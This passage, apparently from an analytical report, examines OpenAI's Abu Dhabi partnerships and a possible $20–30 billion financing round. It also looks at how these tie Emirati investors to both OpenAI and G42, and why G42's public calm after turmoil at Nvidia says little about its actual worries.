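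On 3 November, five days after the first report about Huang, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported that OpenAI had signed a series of agreements in Abu Dhabi involving the government, sovereign investment institutions and energy companies. Regional funds were also reportedly discussing taking part in a possible financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

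The agreements with the government and energy companies make the first halls more useful to OpenAI by giving it customers nearby. But the agreements may not depend on the halls opening on time, because OpenAI can serve an Emirati ministry from a data centre in another country unless the ministry requires its data to stay in the UAE.

The financing round would matter more to the campus. If Stargate UAE's terms matched those of OpenAI's American contracts with Oracle, OpenAI would be committed to spending about $55 billion, and the round would equal between a third and a little over half of that. Only some of the money would go to Abu Dhabi, because OpenAI has many other bills.

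Emirati investors would then have a stake in both OpenAI, the main tenant, and G42, its landlord. MGX has invested in OpenAI since 2024. If an Abu Dhabi fund put another $5 billion into the company, and OpenAI spent part of it on computing at Stargate UAE, some of the money would return to Abu Dhabi as income for G42, which could spend it on more Nvidia chips. While OpenAI grows, each investment supports the next. If OpenAI's revenue disappointed, the fund's shares would lose value just as G42's main tenant was trying to cut costs. Late deliveries from Nvidia would do less damage, since they would delay the income from one site but leave OpenAI's business elsewhere largely intact.

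Lee's report came out nine days before Huang resigned, so it cannot show whether the turmoil affected the talks. Even a delay in the financing would be hard to attribute to the turmoil at Nvidia, because rounds of this size often take months and investors also had a war and OpenAI's costs to consider.

Nvidia had reported no changes to its Gulf deals by 19 November, according to EconoTimes. That was only a week after the resignation, too soon for most companies to have renegotiated a contract.

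### Reading the calm

Peng Xiao and Al Olama may have kept quiet because they thought the campus was safe, but they would have had reason to stay quiet even if they were worried. Criticising Nvidia could have annoyed a supplier they needed. Defending Huang was risky too, because the allegations concerned Chinese intelligence and G42 needs Washington to renew its exemption from chip licences by April.

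During the war, G42 said work on the campus was going to plan while a redesign was reportedly under way, which is another reason not to read much into its public calm. Its executives could have been privately pressing Nvidia for delivery dates in November.

G42's business decisions are better evidence of what it feared. Its executives had reportedly explored selling a majority stake to American companies, which would be a very large concession for access to chips. G42's known precaution against trouble at Nvidia itself was its search for other suppliers in 2025.

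This suggests that G42 worried more about losing Washington's permission than about losing Nvidia as a supplier, though the two pressures are not quite comparable because the US government has set a deadline and Nvidia has not. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) supports this reading. It argues that Trump's approach to the region was transactional and partly meant to consolidate the dominance of American firms there, which would lead a buyer like G42 to put its relationship with the White House first. The clearest sign that G42 had become seriously worried about Nvidia itself would be an order for another company's chips for the halls it has yet to design.
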